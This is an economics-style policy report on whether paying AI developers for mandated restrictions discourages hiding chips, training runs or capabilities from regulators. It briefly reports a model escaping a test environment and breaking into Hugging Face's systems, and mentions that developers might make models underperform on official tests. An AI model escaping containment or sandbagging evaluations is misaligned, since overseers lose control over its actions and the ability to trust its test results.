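# Whether compensating AI developers for mandated restrictions reduces concealment of AI activity

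## Restrictions on AI developers and what could be hidden from a regulator

Governments can restrict developers, the companies that train advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. They may limit the computing power used to train a new model, delay a model's release, or require a developer to register its chips or give them up. These are all mandated restrictions, whether or not the government compensates the developer. A restricted developer loses revenue and may fall behind rivals, so it has a reason to hide some of what it owns or does. Concealment means hiding chips, training, research or test results that the rules require the developer to declare to the regulator.

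Compensation is money or another benefit that a developer receives because of the restriction. The case for it is that a developer that loses less by obeying also gains less by hiding activity. However, compensation also gives developers a reason to overclaim, which means exaggerating their activity or losses to collect more. If another company owns the chips, such as a cloud provider that rents them out, both the restriction and the payment may apply to that company.

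### Training, inference and computing power

An AI model learns most of its behaviour from data rather than from rules written by programmers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides a model's life into development and deployment. During development, engineers choose a design and then train the model on enormous amounts of text, images or other data. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its outputs improve. In deployment, the finished model responds to questions or tasks, and each such use is called an inference. One training run takes far more computing than one inference, but popular products serve so many people that inference uses more computing overall. Estimates from around 2021, cited in the paper, attribute to inference 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use and 80 to 90% of the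 workload at Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business.

Both kinds of work run on AI chips, high-end data-centre processors that developed from graphics hardware. Nvidia's H100 is a well-known example, and analysts often express computing capacity as a multiple of one H100's capacity, in units called H100-equivalents. Developers need large numbers of these chips. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. Some companies own their clusters, but most developers rent from a cloud provider, usually Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

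The scale of the hardware matters to a regulator because developers need that much only until training ends. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running a copy of it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly published models total about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A finished model can therefore be kept almost anywhere, although training it requires an industrial site.

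Regulators who want to measure AI development tend to start with computing power because the other inputs are harder to measure. Anyone can copy data and algorithms with almost no effort or expense, and there is no good unit for a research team's talent. Chips are physical objects with known specifications, so a regulator can count them. They sit in large buildings with heavy power connections, and each chip can do only one job at a time. A handful of factories make nearly all of the advanced ones.

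The count measures a developer's capacity but not what the developer did with it, and Sastry and colleagues point out that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside. Computing power is also a rough guide to what a model can do, and it becomes less accurate over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even at the low end, a limit set at a fixed number of operations allows a stronger model every year unless the regulator keeps lowering it.

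### Restrictions in force and restrictions proposed

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computing power that a developer may use for training or research. In the international regime that Barnett describes, governments would prohibit training runs above a set number of operations, but companies could keep running their existing models. The United States has no such cap. The nearest thing to one is a clause in the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that members of Congress put forward in late 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the clause would allow a federal testing body to limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow or the inputs it uses. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* instead proposes fixing the shares of a company's computing power that go to outside customers and to published safety research.

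A release hold is an order or formal request to delay or narrow the release of a finished model, and US developers have already faced such holds. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes two cases from June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next one. Both restrictions ended within weeks, and neither relied on a statute written for AI. The MONITOR Act, another bill now before Congress, would make the practice routine by requiring approval before an advanced model is released.

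Governments could also limit the use of AI to do AI research, though the limits described here are still only proposals. Models now help design their successors, and many researchers fear that each generation will build the next faster than people can check it. AI Futures Project suggests restricting companies to models that finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months, for this work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, as The National reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Hashim and colleagues interpret the SAFE draft's requirement of "meaningful human oversight" as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

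Registration requires an owner to tell the government what chips it has and where they are. Surrender requires the owner to move the chips into a site that the government monitors, or to sell them to the state. Barnett would have governments gather every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres. The United States introduced a version of registration in October 2023, when an executive order required companies to report the existence, location and total computing power of very large clusters, along with any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

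As of December 2026, the laws that bind developers mostly require disclosure. California's act, in effect since January, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents; New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, as Tam sets out in *United States*. The main federal instrument is an accord that the largest companies signed with President Trump in September. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary and largely about internal and external auditors.

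Congress is considering three bills, SAFE, MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act, that would let the government block dangerous models. The version of FRONTIER introduced in July would have allowed the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's development work over an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for refusal, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). SAFE would also give the secretary emergency powers to halt work. Those powers would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would wait 18 months.

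Not all developers oppose such rules. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. Experts interviewed for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) attributed the request to competition, because no company can credibly slow down alone and each wants an outside party to verify that the others have slowed down too. The same worry can encourage concealment, since a developer that suspects its rivals of continuing in secret has more reason to do so itself.

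### What a developer could conceal

Chips leave the most records. The manufacturer knows how many it made, the seller knows who bought them, and a builder, an electricity supplier and perhaps a cloud provider know where a large cluster is. Barnett also suggests checking with satellite images and studies of the power grid. Sales records are a poor guide to where chips are after the first sale, and smuggled chips may have no formal records at all. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over the alleged diversion of chips to China through a customer called Megaspeed. Hashim and colleagues report that Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion.

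A training run is harder to detect than the chips it runs on. If the developer rents computing power, the cloud provider knows who the customer is and how much capacity they used, but may not know what the job was. Knowledge of a run on the developer's own cluster may stay inside the company, among the engineers who planned and ran it. Sastry and colleagues write that before the 2023 order, the US government typically learned of an advanced model when its developer announced it publicly.

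A developer could also conceal what a model can do, which is known only to the staff who tested it and any outside evaluators the company let in. AI Futures Project raises the possibility that companies would deliberately make a model underperform on official tests, though it expects auditors with enough access to notice. Developers' own knowledge of their models is also incomplete. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a group that supports mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that it is getting harder to understand why models do what they do. A company can fail to report a dangerous ability because it never found it, and outsiders may be unable to tell this from concealment.

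Internal use of a model leaves even less evidence, since no customers use the system. An incident in July 2026 illustrates how outsiders can learn of such a model. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including a research prototype it never meant to release, had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and gone to the police days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. OpenAI did not conceal the incident, since it published the account itself, but Hugging Face was the first outsider with evidence of what the models had done.

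The last category is research results, such as a method that makes training much cheaper, which may exist only in a few files and a few people's heads. Barnett suggests that governments keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work, and observes that fairly few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme would have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. This approach would work less well as AI systems take over more of the research, because there would be fewer people to interview.

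Employees are the only group that would know about every item on this list. AI Futures Project thinks that interviewing whistleblowers and protecting them legally might be enough to verify how a company uses its computing, if the penalties for cheating are harsh. It would prefer auditors who work inside the company with the access of a privileged employee. Of the bills in Congress, SAFE would give that job to government evaluators placed inside developers, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations.

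### Two parts of information asymmetry

Information asymmetry is the gap between what the developer knows about its activity and losses and what the regulator knows. Economists call facts the regulator doesn't know, such as what a model can do or what a delay costs, hidden information. They call actions it doesn't know about, such as an undeclared training run, hidden action, and the two problems call for different remedies.

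If a regulator delays a model's release for 60 days, it can easily check whether the model is on sale, but it cannot check how much the developer loses. The loss depends on how many customers would have signed up, what they would have paid, and what rivals release in the meantime. The developer can estimate this better than anyone else, but if compensation rises with the loss, it has a strong incentive to overstate it. More inspectors would help little because no log or meter records the loss, so getting an honest estimate depends mostly on the terms of the payment.

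Whether an undeclared training run took place, by contrast, is a matter of fact. A run uses electricity and people, so an inspector or a witness can in principle establish that it happened. A developer considering such a run weighs the gain from it against the chance of being caught and the penalty that would follow. A payment can affect this decision only if the developer would lose it on being caught.

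AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, since most projects are probably a bit of both. An auditor might watch every experiment in such a project and still not know whether the rule allows it.

### Forms of compensation

Cash is the most flexible form of compensation, but it depends most on an estimate of the developer's loss. Buying the developer's equipment avoids part of that difficulty, because the government pays for chips it can count and test, at a price that the used hardware market helps to set. Subsidised electricity is worth something only to a company that keeps its chips running, so it suits a rule requiring chips to be moved to monitored sites better than one requiring a developer to use fewer of them.

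A government that stops a developer from training new models can still let it sell access to its old ones, at no cost to the treasury. AI Futures Project and Barnett both include this in their plans, Barnett partly because it lowers the economic cost of restraint and makes restraint politically easier. This is compensation in a loose sense, since the developer keeps income it already had.

Governments can also compensate developers with rights, which requires no public money. Under a cap with tradable permits, a regulator may give developers some permits for free, which they can use or sell. If it allots the permits according to past activity, developers gain by overstating that activity. Governments can also extend a developer's exclusive rights, for example by giving one that delayed its product extra months of protection from copying. Customers pay for the extension through higher prices,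 and it is worth most to the developer whose model would have sold best.

There is little evidence from AI on whether any of these payments reduces concealment, because caps, research limits and the surrender of chips are still proposals and the release holds of 2026 ended within weeks. The measured evidence comes from other fields, where governments have paid people to hand over property, cut back an activity or report bad news about themselves.

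## How a payment changes the decision to hide

A developer that hides a training run is gambling that the regulator will not find it, while one that declares the run and obeys the restriction knows in advance what it will receive. Economists compare a gamble with a certain amount by calculating the gamble's expected value, which is the sum of each possible result multiplied by its probability.

A developer deciding whether to hide activity weighs four quantities. B is what it gains from concealed activity if nobody discovers it, p is the probability that the regulator detects the activity, F is the penalty if that happens, and C is the compensation for declaring the activity and complying. We assume that the regulator stops any activity it detects, so detected activity earns nothing, and that the developer is risk neutral, meaning it cares only about expected value.

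### Full hiding and partial hiding

Under full hiding, the developer declares nothing and so gives up any compensation. It gains B with probability 1 − p and pays F with probability p, which makes full hiding worth

(1 − p)B − pF

An honest declaration earns the developer the payment C, so declaring is at least as profitable as hiding when C is at least as large as the expected gain from hiding. For example, suppose that an undetected run gains the developer $100 million (B) and the penalty for a detected one is $50 million. If the regulator detects four hidden runs in ten, hiding is worth 60 − 20 = $40 million on average, so a payment of $40 million is enough. If it detects one in ten, hiding is worth 90 − 5 = $85 million, and the payment has to be $85 million. The payment never has to exceed B, however poor the inspections are, because a developer cannot gain more than B by hiding everything.

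Under partial hiding, the developer declares some of its activity, takes the compensation and conceals the rest. If the regulator misses the concealed part, the developer has both B and C. If the regulator finds it, the developer pays F and has to return the compensation. Partial hiding is therefore worth (1 − p)(B + C) − pF, and honesty pays when

C ≥ [(1 − p)B − pF] / p

This payment is the earlier amount divided by p. In the example, it rises from 40 to 100 when p is 0.4, and from 85 to 850 when p is 0.1.

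| Detection probability | Smallest payment that stops full hiding | Smallest payment that stops partial hiding | Smallest penalty that stops both without payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 70 | 350 | 400 |
| 0.1 | 85 | 850 | 900 |

The payments differ so much because a developer that hides everything is certain to lose the compensation, while one that hides only part of its activity loses it only if caught. If the chance of detection is 10%, each extra dollar of compensation raises the expected cost of partial hiding by only ten cents.

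A payment between the two thresholds changes the form of concealment without ending it. With p at 0.4 and a payment of 70, honesty is worth 70 to the developer, full hiding 40 and partial hiding 82. The developer would therefore declare some of its activity, collect the payment and keep hiding the rest. A regulator that judged the scheme by the number of declarations would think it was working.

The table uses the same B and p for both kinds of hiding, which probably exaggerates the appeal of partial hiding. A developer that hides only a fifth of its activity might gain 20 instead of 100. If the penalty stays at 50, then at p = 0.4 the penalty alone outweighs the gain and no payment is necessary. At p = 0.1 the payment still has to be 130, more than the gain from hiding everything. The detection probability may also change once a developer declares some of its activity. It could rise because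 inspectors at a declared site might find traces of an undeclared one, or fall because a small hidden project leaves fewer traces than a large one.

### Payments that a cheat can lose

These results assume a conditional payment, which goes only to developers that declare and comply, and which they must repay if the regulator finds they hid something. If the government instead pays all developers the same amount, whatever they declare, and never asks for the money back, honesty is worth C and hiding is worth C + (1 − p)B − pF. The payment cancels out, so its size doesn't affect the developer's choice. A general subsidy for AI companies would work this way. It might win their support for a law, but it would give them no new reason to be honest, except perhaps by leaving a poor company with more money for a court to seize.

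Requiring a declaration helps only a little if a developer caught cheating keeps the payment. The payment still discourages full hiding, since a developer that declares nothing never receives it. As before, it does not discourage partial hiding, because a developer that declares only some of its activity keeps the same payment as an honest one. If the regulator can recover half of the money, the necessary payment is twice as large as with full recovery, at 200 for p = 0.4 and 1,700 for p = 0.1. A reliable way of recovering the money may therefore encourage honest declarations more than a larger payment would.

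Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, studied the same problem in officials who might take bribes. In their model, a government sets wages over two periods so that an official has too much to lose by taking a bribe. If an official who is caught loses both the job and the bribe, the final wage has to exceed what the official could earn elsewhere by (1 − p)/p times the bribe. This is the partial-hiding formula with no separate penalty. The government can recover the expense of the high wage by charging officials a fee when they take the job.

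Under a deposit scheme, each developer would hand over money before starting work and get it back, perhaps with interest, after a period in which the regulator found nothing hidden. The deposit deters partial hiding as much as compensation of the same size, and costs the public far less. The regulator also doesn't have to collect from a company that has already spent the money. However, a developer must be able to raise the sum at the start.

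Paying in instalments also lets the government withhold money from a developer caught hiding activity, but the incentive to comply weakens over time. A developer due ten yearly payments of 20 would lose 200 if the regulator caught it and cut it off before the first payment, but only 20 if this happened just before the last. The temptation to hide is therefore strongest just before the scheme ends, unless the government holds back a larger final payment.

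The government could also pay only those developers it has inspected and found honest. This greatly reduces the cost if inspections never miss anything and p is low only because they are rare. At p = 0.1 the payment has to be 850, but only one honest developer in ten receives it, so the average cost is 85 per honest developer. If the regulator instead inspects everyone but misses nine hidden projects in ten, it has to pay 850 to every honest developer. Random inspection with a large reward therefore suits records that an inspector can check completely, such as the number of chips in a known building, but it does little about a second building that the inspector doesn't know exists.

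### Penalties in place of payments

The idea that an offender weighs a gamble comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time and resources. A higher chance of conviction, a heavier punishment, or a higher lawful income reduces offending. Compensation raises a developer's lawful income because the developer earns it by obeying the restrictions.

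For partial hiding, a little algebra turns the condition for honesty into

C + F ≥ (1 − p)B / p

The left side is everything that a detected developer loses. A dollar of penalty therefore deters partial hiding as much as a dollar of repayable compensation, and it costs the government much less, because honest developers collect compensation but never pay the penalty. At p = 0.4, raising the penalty from 50 to 150 makes any payment unnecessary. Against full hiding, however, a dollar of compensation deters more than a dollar of penalty, because the developer gives up the compensation for certain but pays the penalty only if detected. At p = 0.1, one dollar of compensation deters as much as ten dollars of penalty.

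If offenders are risk neutral, Becker's reasoning implies that the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few enormously, because only the product of the probability and the punishment matters to offenders, and police and courts are expensive. One obstacle is that offenders have limited wealth. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) sets a maximum penalty, interpreted as the offender's wealth. A fine above that would bankrupt a developer without adding to deterrence. In the example, if a developer can pay no more than 300, then at p = 0.1 the government still has to offer 60 to stop full hiding and 600 to stop partial hiding.

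Heavier penalties can also make conviction less likely because, as Becker acknowledged, judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment seems too harsh. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* examines why employers spend so much on watching their staff when, in theory, they should check rarely and set huge penalties. The reasons it considers include legal limits on penalty clauses in contracts and the damage to morale. Constitutional limits also constrain governments, as does the general belief that a punishment should fit the offence.

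Better detection avoids most of these problems, and in this model it lowers the payment needed to stop partial hiding more than a heavier penalty does. With p at 0.1, doubling the penalty from 50 to 100 lowers that payment from 850 to 800. Doubling the detection probability instead lowers it to 350, because the developer is then also twice as likely to lose its compensation and less likely to enjoy the gain. Raskolnikov and Dari-Mattiacci (2021) similarly find that a higher probability of detection deters more than a higher penalty in schemes that include rewards and that nobody can leave. They also find that if people can opt out, a regulator can no longer make up for a change in one by adjusting the other.

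A developer's attitude to risk also affects how much compensation it would need to be honest. Becker showed that offenders who enjoy risk respond more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment, while those who dislike risk respond more to the size. In the estimates he cited for seven serious crimes in the United States, offenders usually responded more to probability. A cautious developer would accept less compensation than the formulas require, since honesty removes its uncertainty, while one willing to risk the company to overtake a rival would want more.

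### Lower penalties for those who report themselves

A regulator can also encourage honesty by penalizing offenders less if they come forward. Many laws already do this. Kaplow and Shavell mention the American hazardous waste law, under which failing to report a spill can bring fines or prison on top of any penalty for the spill itself.

In their basic model, a person has committed a harmful act and has already benefited from it. The authority examines people with probability p and fines those it finds guilty. Anyone who confesses first pays a smaller sum and avoids examination. An offender who would face a fine of 50 with probability 0.4 expects to lose 20, so they will confess if the charge for confessing is 20 or less. Setting the charge at exactly 20 leaves the original temptation to commit the act unchanged, but the authority saves money because it no longer has to examine the people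 who confess.

Kaplow and Shavell prove that adding self-reporting to any system of random examination can produce the same behaviour at lower cost. The basic proof assumes that offenders are risk neutral, that examinations are accurate and that fines cost nothing to impose. The result also holds for offenders who dislike risk and for examinations that are sometimes wrong. It can fail if processing the reports and collecting the payments costs too much.

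Unlike these offenders, a developer with a hidden run still in progress has not yet collected the gain, and the regulator will stop the run if the developer reports it. The most the developer would pay to come forward is pF − (1 − p)B, which in the example is 20 − 60, or −40. A negative charge is a payment, and 40 is the compensation that stops full hiding at that detection probability. A reduced penalty and compensation are therefore positive and negative values of the same charge. A reduced penalty is enough for a developer with little left to gain from the violation, but a developer with a profitable run ahead of it may need to be offered money. Kaplow and Shavell excluded rewards from their main model but noted that allowing them, up to some limit, would not change the results.

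The second model is closer to partial hiding because it includes several harmful acts of different severity, so an offender can confess to a minor one and conceal something worse. The best system imposes the largest possible penalty for a false report and nothing extra for a true one. The authority most often examines people who report nothing. It examines people less often the worse the act they admit to, and does not examine those who admit to the worst. This means a developer that makes a small declaration should still be subject to inspection. The parallel is imperfect, because an admission in the model always costs the offender money, while developers may exaggerate a declaration that earns them compensation.

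Kaplow and Shavell observed that laws often reduce the penalty only modestly for people who come forward, even when punishment is far from certain. A 10% discount won't persuade anyone to come forward if they think the regulator has only a 40% chance of finding out.

### Combining rewards and threats

Rewards and penalties of equal size have the same effect on a simple choice between obeying and disobeying, but their costs differ. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest (2010), in *Carrots, sticks, and the multiplication effect*, point out that a threat that succeeds is never carried out, so the person making it can use it again. A reward must be paid each time someone complies. A government restricting ten developers for five years would have to pay for fifty developer-years of compliance, while one credible threat might be enough to secure the same compliance.

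*The Rise of Carrots and the Decline of Sticks* (De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2013) argues that rewards are better than penalties when lawmakers do not know exactly what to expect from people, or when a law demands much more of some people than of others. In the second case, penalties would impoverish the people who have to make the greatest effort. A compute cap would burden a handful of developers far more than other companies, so there is a case for compensating them even if the payment has no effect on concealment.

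Ben-Shahar and Bradford (2011), in *Reversible Rewards*, propose using the same money as either a reward or a punishment. In their example, a violator gains $80 from an activity that causes the enforcer $100 of harm. Punishment costs the enforcer $1.50 for every dollar of loss it inflicts. An $80 punishment would therefore cost $120, more than the harm, so the violator has no reason to believe the threat. The enforcer could pay the violator $80 to stop, but it can spend less by putting $48 into a fund and giving up the right to take the money back. If the violator stops, it receives the $48. If it refuses, the money can be used only to punish it, and $48 buys a punishment of $32. That would leave the violator with $48 of its $80 gain, the same amount as the reward it turned down.

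The fund can be even smaller if punishment also stops the harm. The enforcer would then be willing to spend up to $100 of its own money to punish a violation that had already begun, so a deposit of slightly more than $8 is enough to make the threat credible.

These figures assume the enforcer always knows about a violation. If it noticed only one violation in ten, the $48 fund would have to grow to $75, close to the price of a simple reward. The proposal therefore does little about weak detection and much more about weak political will. Ben-Shahar and Bradford apply it to offshore oil drilling, where companies may expect the government to go easy on them because the country needs oil and politicians need donations. AI companies might expect similar leniency. Money already set aside for enforcement would also bind a later administration that cared less about the rules. When they wrote, Ben-Shahar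 and Bradford knew of no one who had used the full scheme.

### Where the calculation could go wrong

A developer acts on its own estimate of p, the probability of detection, and the regulator doesn't know that estimate. The payment needed to prevent partial hiding is very sensitive to it. If a developer puts p at 0.3 instead of 0.4, that payment rises from 100 to 183, whereas the payment needed to prevent full hiding rises only from 40 to 55. Kaplow and Shavell note that even under a well-designed system, some people fail to report because they underestimate the risk, some because they don't realise that the rule covers what they did, and others because they know that detection is unlikely in their own circumstances.

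That last group is a particular problem for a uniform payment. Suppose that half of developers face a detection probability of 0.4 and the other half 0.1, and that the regulator sets the payment using the average, 0.25. The formula for partial hiding then gives a payment of 250. The first half receive 150 more than necessary. The second half would need 850, so they take the money and hide anyway.

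Inspectors also sometimes accuse innocent developers, which is a real danger when the rules depend on unclear distinctions, such as the one between safety research and other AI research. If an honest developer has a 5% chance of wrongly losing its compensation and paying the penalty, honesty is risky too, so the payment needed to stop partial hiding rises. It goes from 100 to about 121 at p = 0.4, and from 850 to 1,750 at p = 0.1. The increase is larger at p = 0.1 because inspectors are then only twice as likely to punish a cheat as an honest developer.

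A reward can attract cheats if inspectors sometimes pass violators by mistake. Dari-Mattiacci and Raskolnikov (2020), in *Unexpected Effects of Expected Sanctions*, consider people who can stay out of a regulated activity, under a regulator that inspects everyone but judges correctly only three times in four. Among those with little to gain from taking part, a fine of 1 leads a quarter to participate and obey, and the rest stay away. If a reward of 1 replaces the fine, all of them participate. Half obey, twice as many as before, but the other half break the rule and hope the inspector passes them by mistake. The result depends on both inspection errors and a free choice to participate, so it applies most directly to a voluntary scheme that pays any company willing to register.

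Another weakness is that the decision to hide a run is made by managers, who may not bear the company's losses. Suppose a research director would earn a bonus of 2 if a hidden run succeeded. With p at 0.1, the director's expected gain from the bonus is 1.8, so only a personal loss of more than 18 if caught would deter them. The company's compensation doesn't affect this calculation unless the director's pay depends on it. Angelucci and Han, in a study of corporate crime, note that reporting schemes for companies reduce the company's penalty and often protect the employees involved as well. Separate schemes for employees who report are rare. A regulator that paid only the company would rely on the board to pass the incentive down to the people who know about the run.

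### Experiments with rewards for honest taxpayers

Tax evasion is a close parallel to partial hiding, since most people who evade tax declare part of their income and conceal the rest. Researchers have also used tax to test whether rewards change how people respond to a rule, apart from the effect of the money itself. A reward might weaken people's sense of duty by turning an obligation into a transaction, or it might strengthen it. *What Goes Around Comes Around* (Kastlunger, Muehlbacher and colleagues, 2011) describes rewards as a way for tax authorities to show honest taxpayers respect and gratitude.

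The evidence is limited. In *Rewarding Honest Taxpayers*, Feld, Frey and Torgler (2006) complained that research on tax compliance had largely ignored rewards. Five years later, Kastlunger and colleagues knew of only three published experiments on them.

One laboratory experiment offered honest taxpayers the chance to win a lottery. *Fighting Income Tax Evasion with Positive Rewards* reports significantly higher compliance with the lottery than without it. Men evaded far more tax than women and responded more strongly to the prize.

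*A Self-Funding Reward Mechanism for Tax Compliance* tested something close to the payment after inspection described earlier. In both versions of the experiment, the authority fined participants it caught evading and distributed the money to others. One version treated people who had passed an audit the same as people who had never faced one, while the other directed the money towards those who had passed. Compliance was higher in the second version when the taxes produced a benefit for the group. Purely symbolic rewards for passing an audit had no such effect, which suggests that the money mattered more than the recognition. The scheme also needed no outside funding, but the fines that fund the rewards shrink as more people comply.

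In a third laboratory experiment, reported in *The effects of rewards on tax compliance decisions*, rewards instead reduced compliance overall. People who received a reward were no more honest than before, and those who did not receive one became less honest. If developers reacted in the same way, compensating only the largest companies could increase concealment among their smaller rivals by more than it reduced concealment among the companies paid.

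In these experiments, individuals made decisions about their own money. A developer's lawyers and finance staff would probably calculate more carefully than a taxpayer in a laboratory, so the formulas are a better guide to the developer's behaviour. But individual employees decide whether to help with concealment or report it, and their sense of fairness may matter as much as the company's calculations.

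## Setting the payment when only the developer knows its losses

The smallest payment that stops concealment depends on how much the developer would gain by hiding its activity, and usually only the developer knows that amount. A developer whose computing is limited without payment gains by understating what it does, because the regulator cannot enforce the limit on activity it doesn't know about. If the government pays for losses, the developer gains by overstating them, so compensation can replace concealment with exaggerated claims.

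Overclaiming is probably less dangerous than concealment. An exaggerated loss wastes public money, but the regulator still knows that the project exists and can check that it has stopped. A hidden training run defeats the purpose of the rule. A government worried mainly about dangerous models might therefore tolerate a lot of exaggeration in return for complete declarations. But a developer can also do both, exaggerating the value of a project it gives up while secretly continuing another.

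### Two developers under the same cap

Suppose a compute cap would cost one developer $20 million and another $80 million, perhaps because the second needs a new model to keep its customers. The regulator knows that one developer has a low loss and the other a high loss, but not which is which. Paying a developer its full loss removes the gain from full hiding no matter how poor inspections are, so the regulator would like to pay the first $20 million and the second $80 million, or $100 million in total.

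If the regulator pays whatever loss each developer reports, both will report 80, and the developer that loses only 20 will gain 60 by doing so. A flat payment of 80, the least that would satisfy the high-loss developer, also costs the regulator 160 in total, though neither developer has to lie. A flat payment of 50 would cost only 100, but it would overpay the low-loss developer by 30 and underpay the high-loss developer by 30. The high-loss developer, which has the most to gain from evading the cap, would then be the one with a reason to evade it.

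Regulators of monopolies such as electricity companies have a similar problem, because the company knows its costs and they do not. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, worked out the best policy for such a regulator. The regulator announces in advance the price and subsidy for each cost the firm might report, and chooses them so that the firm never gains by lying. A firm that reports a high cost may charge a higher price but sells less as a result. This deters a low-cost firm from overstating its cost, because it earns more on each unit and so loses more by selling fewer.

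Under a compute cap, a lighter restriction can serve the same purpose as lower sales. The regulator offers two contracts, one paying 50 for accepting the full cap and the other paying 40 for accepting a cap half as strict, which we can assume causes half the loss. The high-loss developer chooses the half cap because the payment exactly covers its loss of 40, while the full cap would leave it 30 worse off. The low-loss developer would gain 30 from either contract, so adding one dollar to the payment for the full cap persuades it to accept that contract. The developers' choices reveal their losses, so nobody has to estimate them.

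| Cap on the high-loss developer | Payment to the high-loss developer | Payment to the low-loss developer | Total | Excess over actual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 80 | 80 | 160 | 60 |
| Half | 40 | 50 | 90 | 30 |
| None | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Economists call the excess an information rent, meaning income earned only by knowing something others do not. This rent makes restricting the high-loss developer expensive. Applying the full cap to that developer raises the government's bill by 140, although the developer loses only 80. The other 60 goes to the low-loss developer to stop it from pretending its losses are high. If the government counts every dollar it pays as a cost, it should impose the full cap on both only if restricting the high-loss developer is worth more than 140 to it. The half cap is best only in some cases, for example if the first cuts in computing hurt a developer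 less than later ones.

This is awkward for AI because the developer with the most to lose gets the lightest cap, and that developer may be closest to a powerful new model, whose training the government most wants to stop. The example assumes that restricting either developer is equally useful. If that is wrong, the regulator may have to pay the full 160.

The menu also needs a budget. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) studied Baron and Myerson's problem for a state that cannot pay or charge the firm. They found conditions under which the best policy is a simple price ceiling.

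### Losses that show up later

Baron and Myerson assumed that the regulator never sees the firm's costs. In practice, the regulator can often see them in the accounts afterwards, but cannot tell whether the managers tried to keep them down. Laffont and Tirole (1986) analysed this situation in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*. Refunding whatever the firm spends gives it no reason to economise, while a fixed payment does but overpays firms with low costs. Oxera's *In praise of the economics of regulation* (2018) describes Laffont and Tirole's solution as a menu of contracts that share costs between the firm and its customers in different proportions.

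Suppose that each developer could reduce its loss by 15 by moving staff and chips to products that the cap allows, but that the move would cause its managers trouble equivalent to a loss of 5. If the regulator refunds measured losses in full, neither developer makes the move, and the regulator pays 100 in total. If it pays both the same fixed sum, both make the move, but the sum has to be 70 to satisfy the high-loss developer, so the regulator pays 140 in total.

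Now suppose each developer can choose between a full refund and a fixed payment of 12. The low-loss developer takes the 12, because it can spend 5 to reduce its loss to 5 and keep the remaining 2. The high-loss developer takes the refund of 80, so the total bill is 92. The fixed payment can be this low because a firm that could not manage on it has another option, as lecture notes from ISEG, a business school in Lisbon, point out about price caps. The drawback is that the high-loss developer does nothing to reduce its loss.

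Audits can also discourage false claims. In Baron and Besanko's *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (1984), the regulator audits firms that report high costs and orders a refund if their true costs are lower. If developers caught making false claims only have to return the excess, the regulator has to audit every large claim to deter them. In the example, if a low-loss developer caught claiming 80 forfeits the whole payment, the regulator has to audit three-quarters of large claims. With an additional fine of 100, auditing one-third is enough.

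Kaplow and Shavell recommended the opposite for confessions, with examiners looking mostly at people who admit to nothing. A regulator that pays for losses therefore has to watch both developers that declare little activity and those that claim large losses.

In a scheme that runs for several years, a developer's first choice reveals its loss. Laffont and Tirole (1988) extended their analysis to repeated dealings, in which a regulator can use what it learned in one period to tighten the terms in the next. Suppose the menu of 50 and 40 applies in the first year, and in the second the government offers each developer exactly its revealed loss for accepting the full cap. A low-loss developer that posed as a high-loss one in the first year would gain an extra 60 in the second. The first-year payment for the full cap would have to rise from 50 to 110 to make honesty worthwhile. But a high-loss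 developer that could leave the scheme after a year would then choose the full cap too, gaining 30, so the menu would no longer separate the two. The government could avoid this by fixing the terms for several years, if developers believed it would keep to them.

### Setting two motives against each other

Some people have reasons both to overstate and to understate the same fact. *Countervailing incentives in agency problems* (Lewis and Sappington, 1989) shows how a contract can exploit this. For instance, a firm's equipment may be either expensive to buy and cheap to run, or cheap to buy and expensive to run. If the firm exaggerates its running costs to get a higher price, it implies that the equipment was cheap to buy, which weakens its claim to a lump sum. Its reasons to overstate and to understate its running costs therefore partly cancel.

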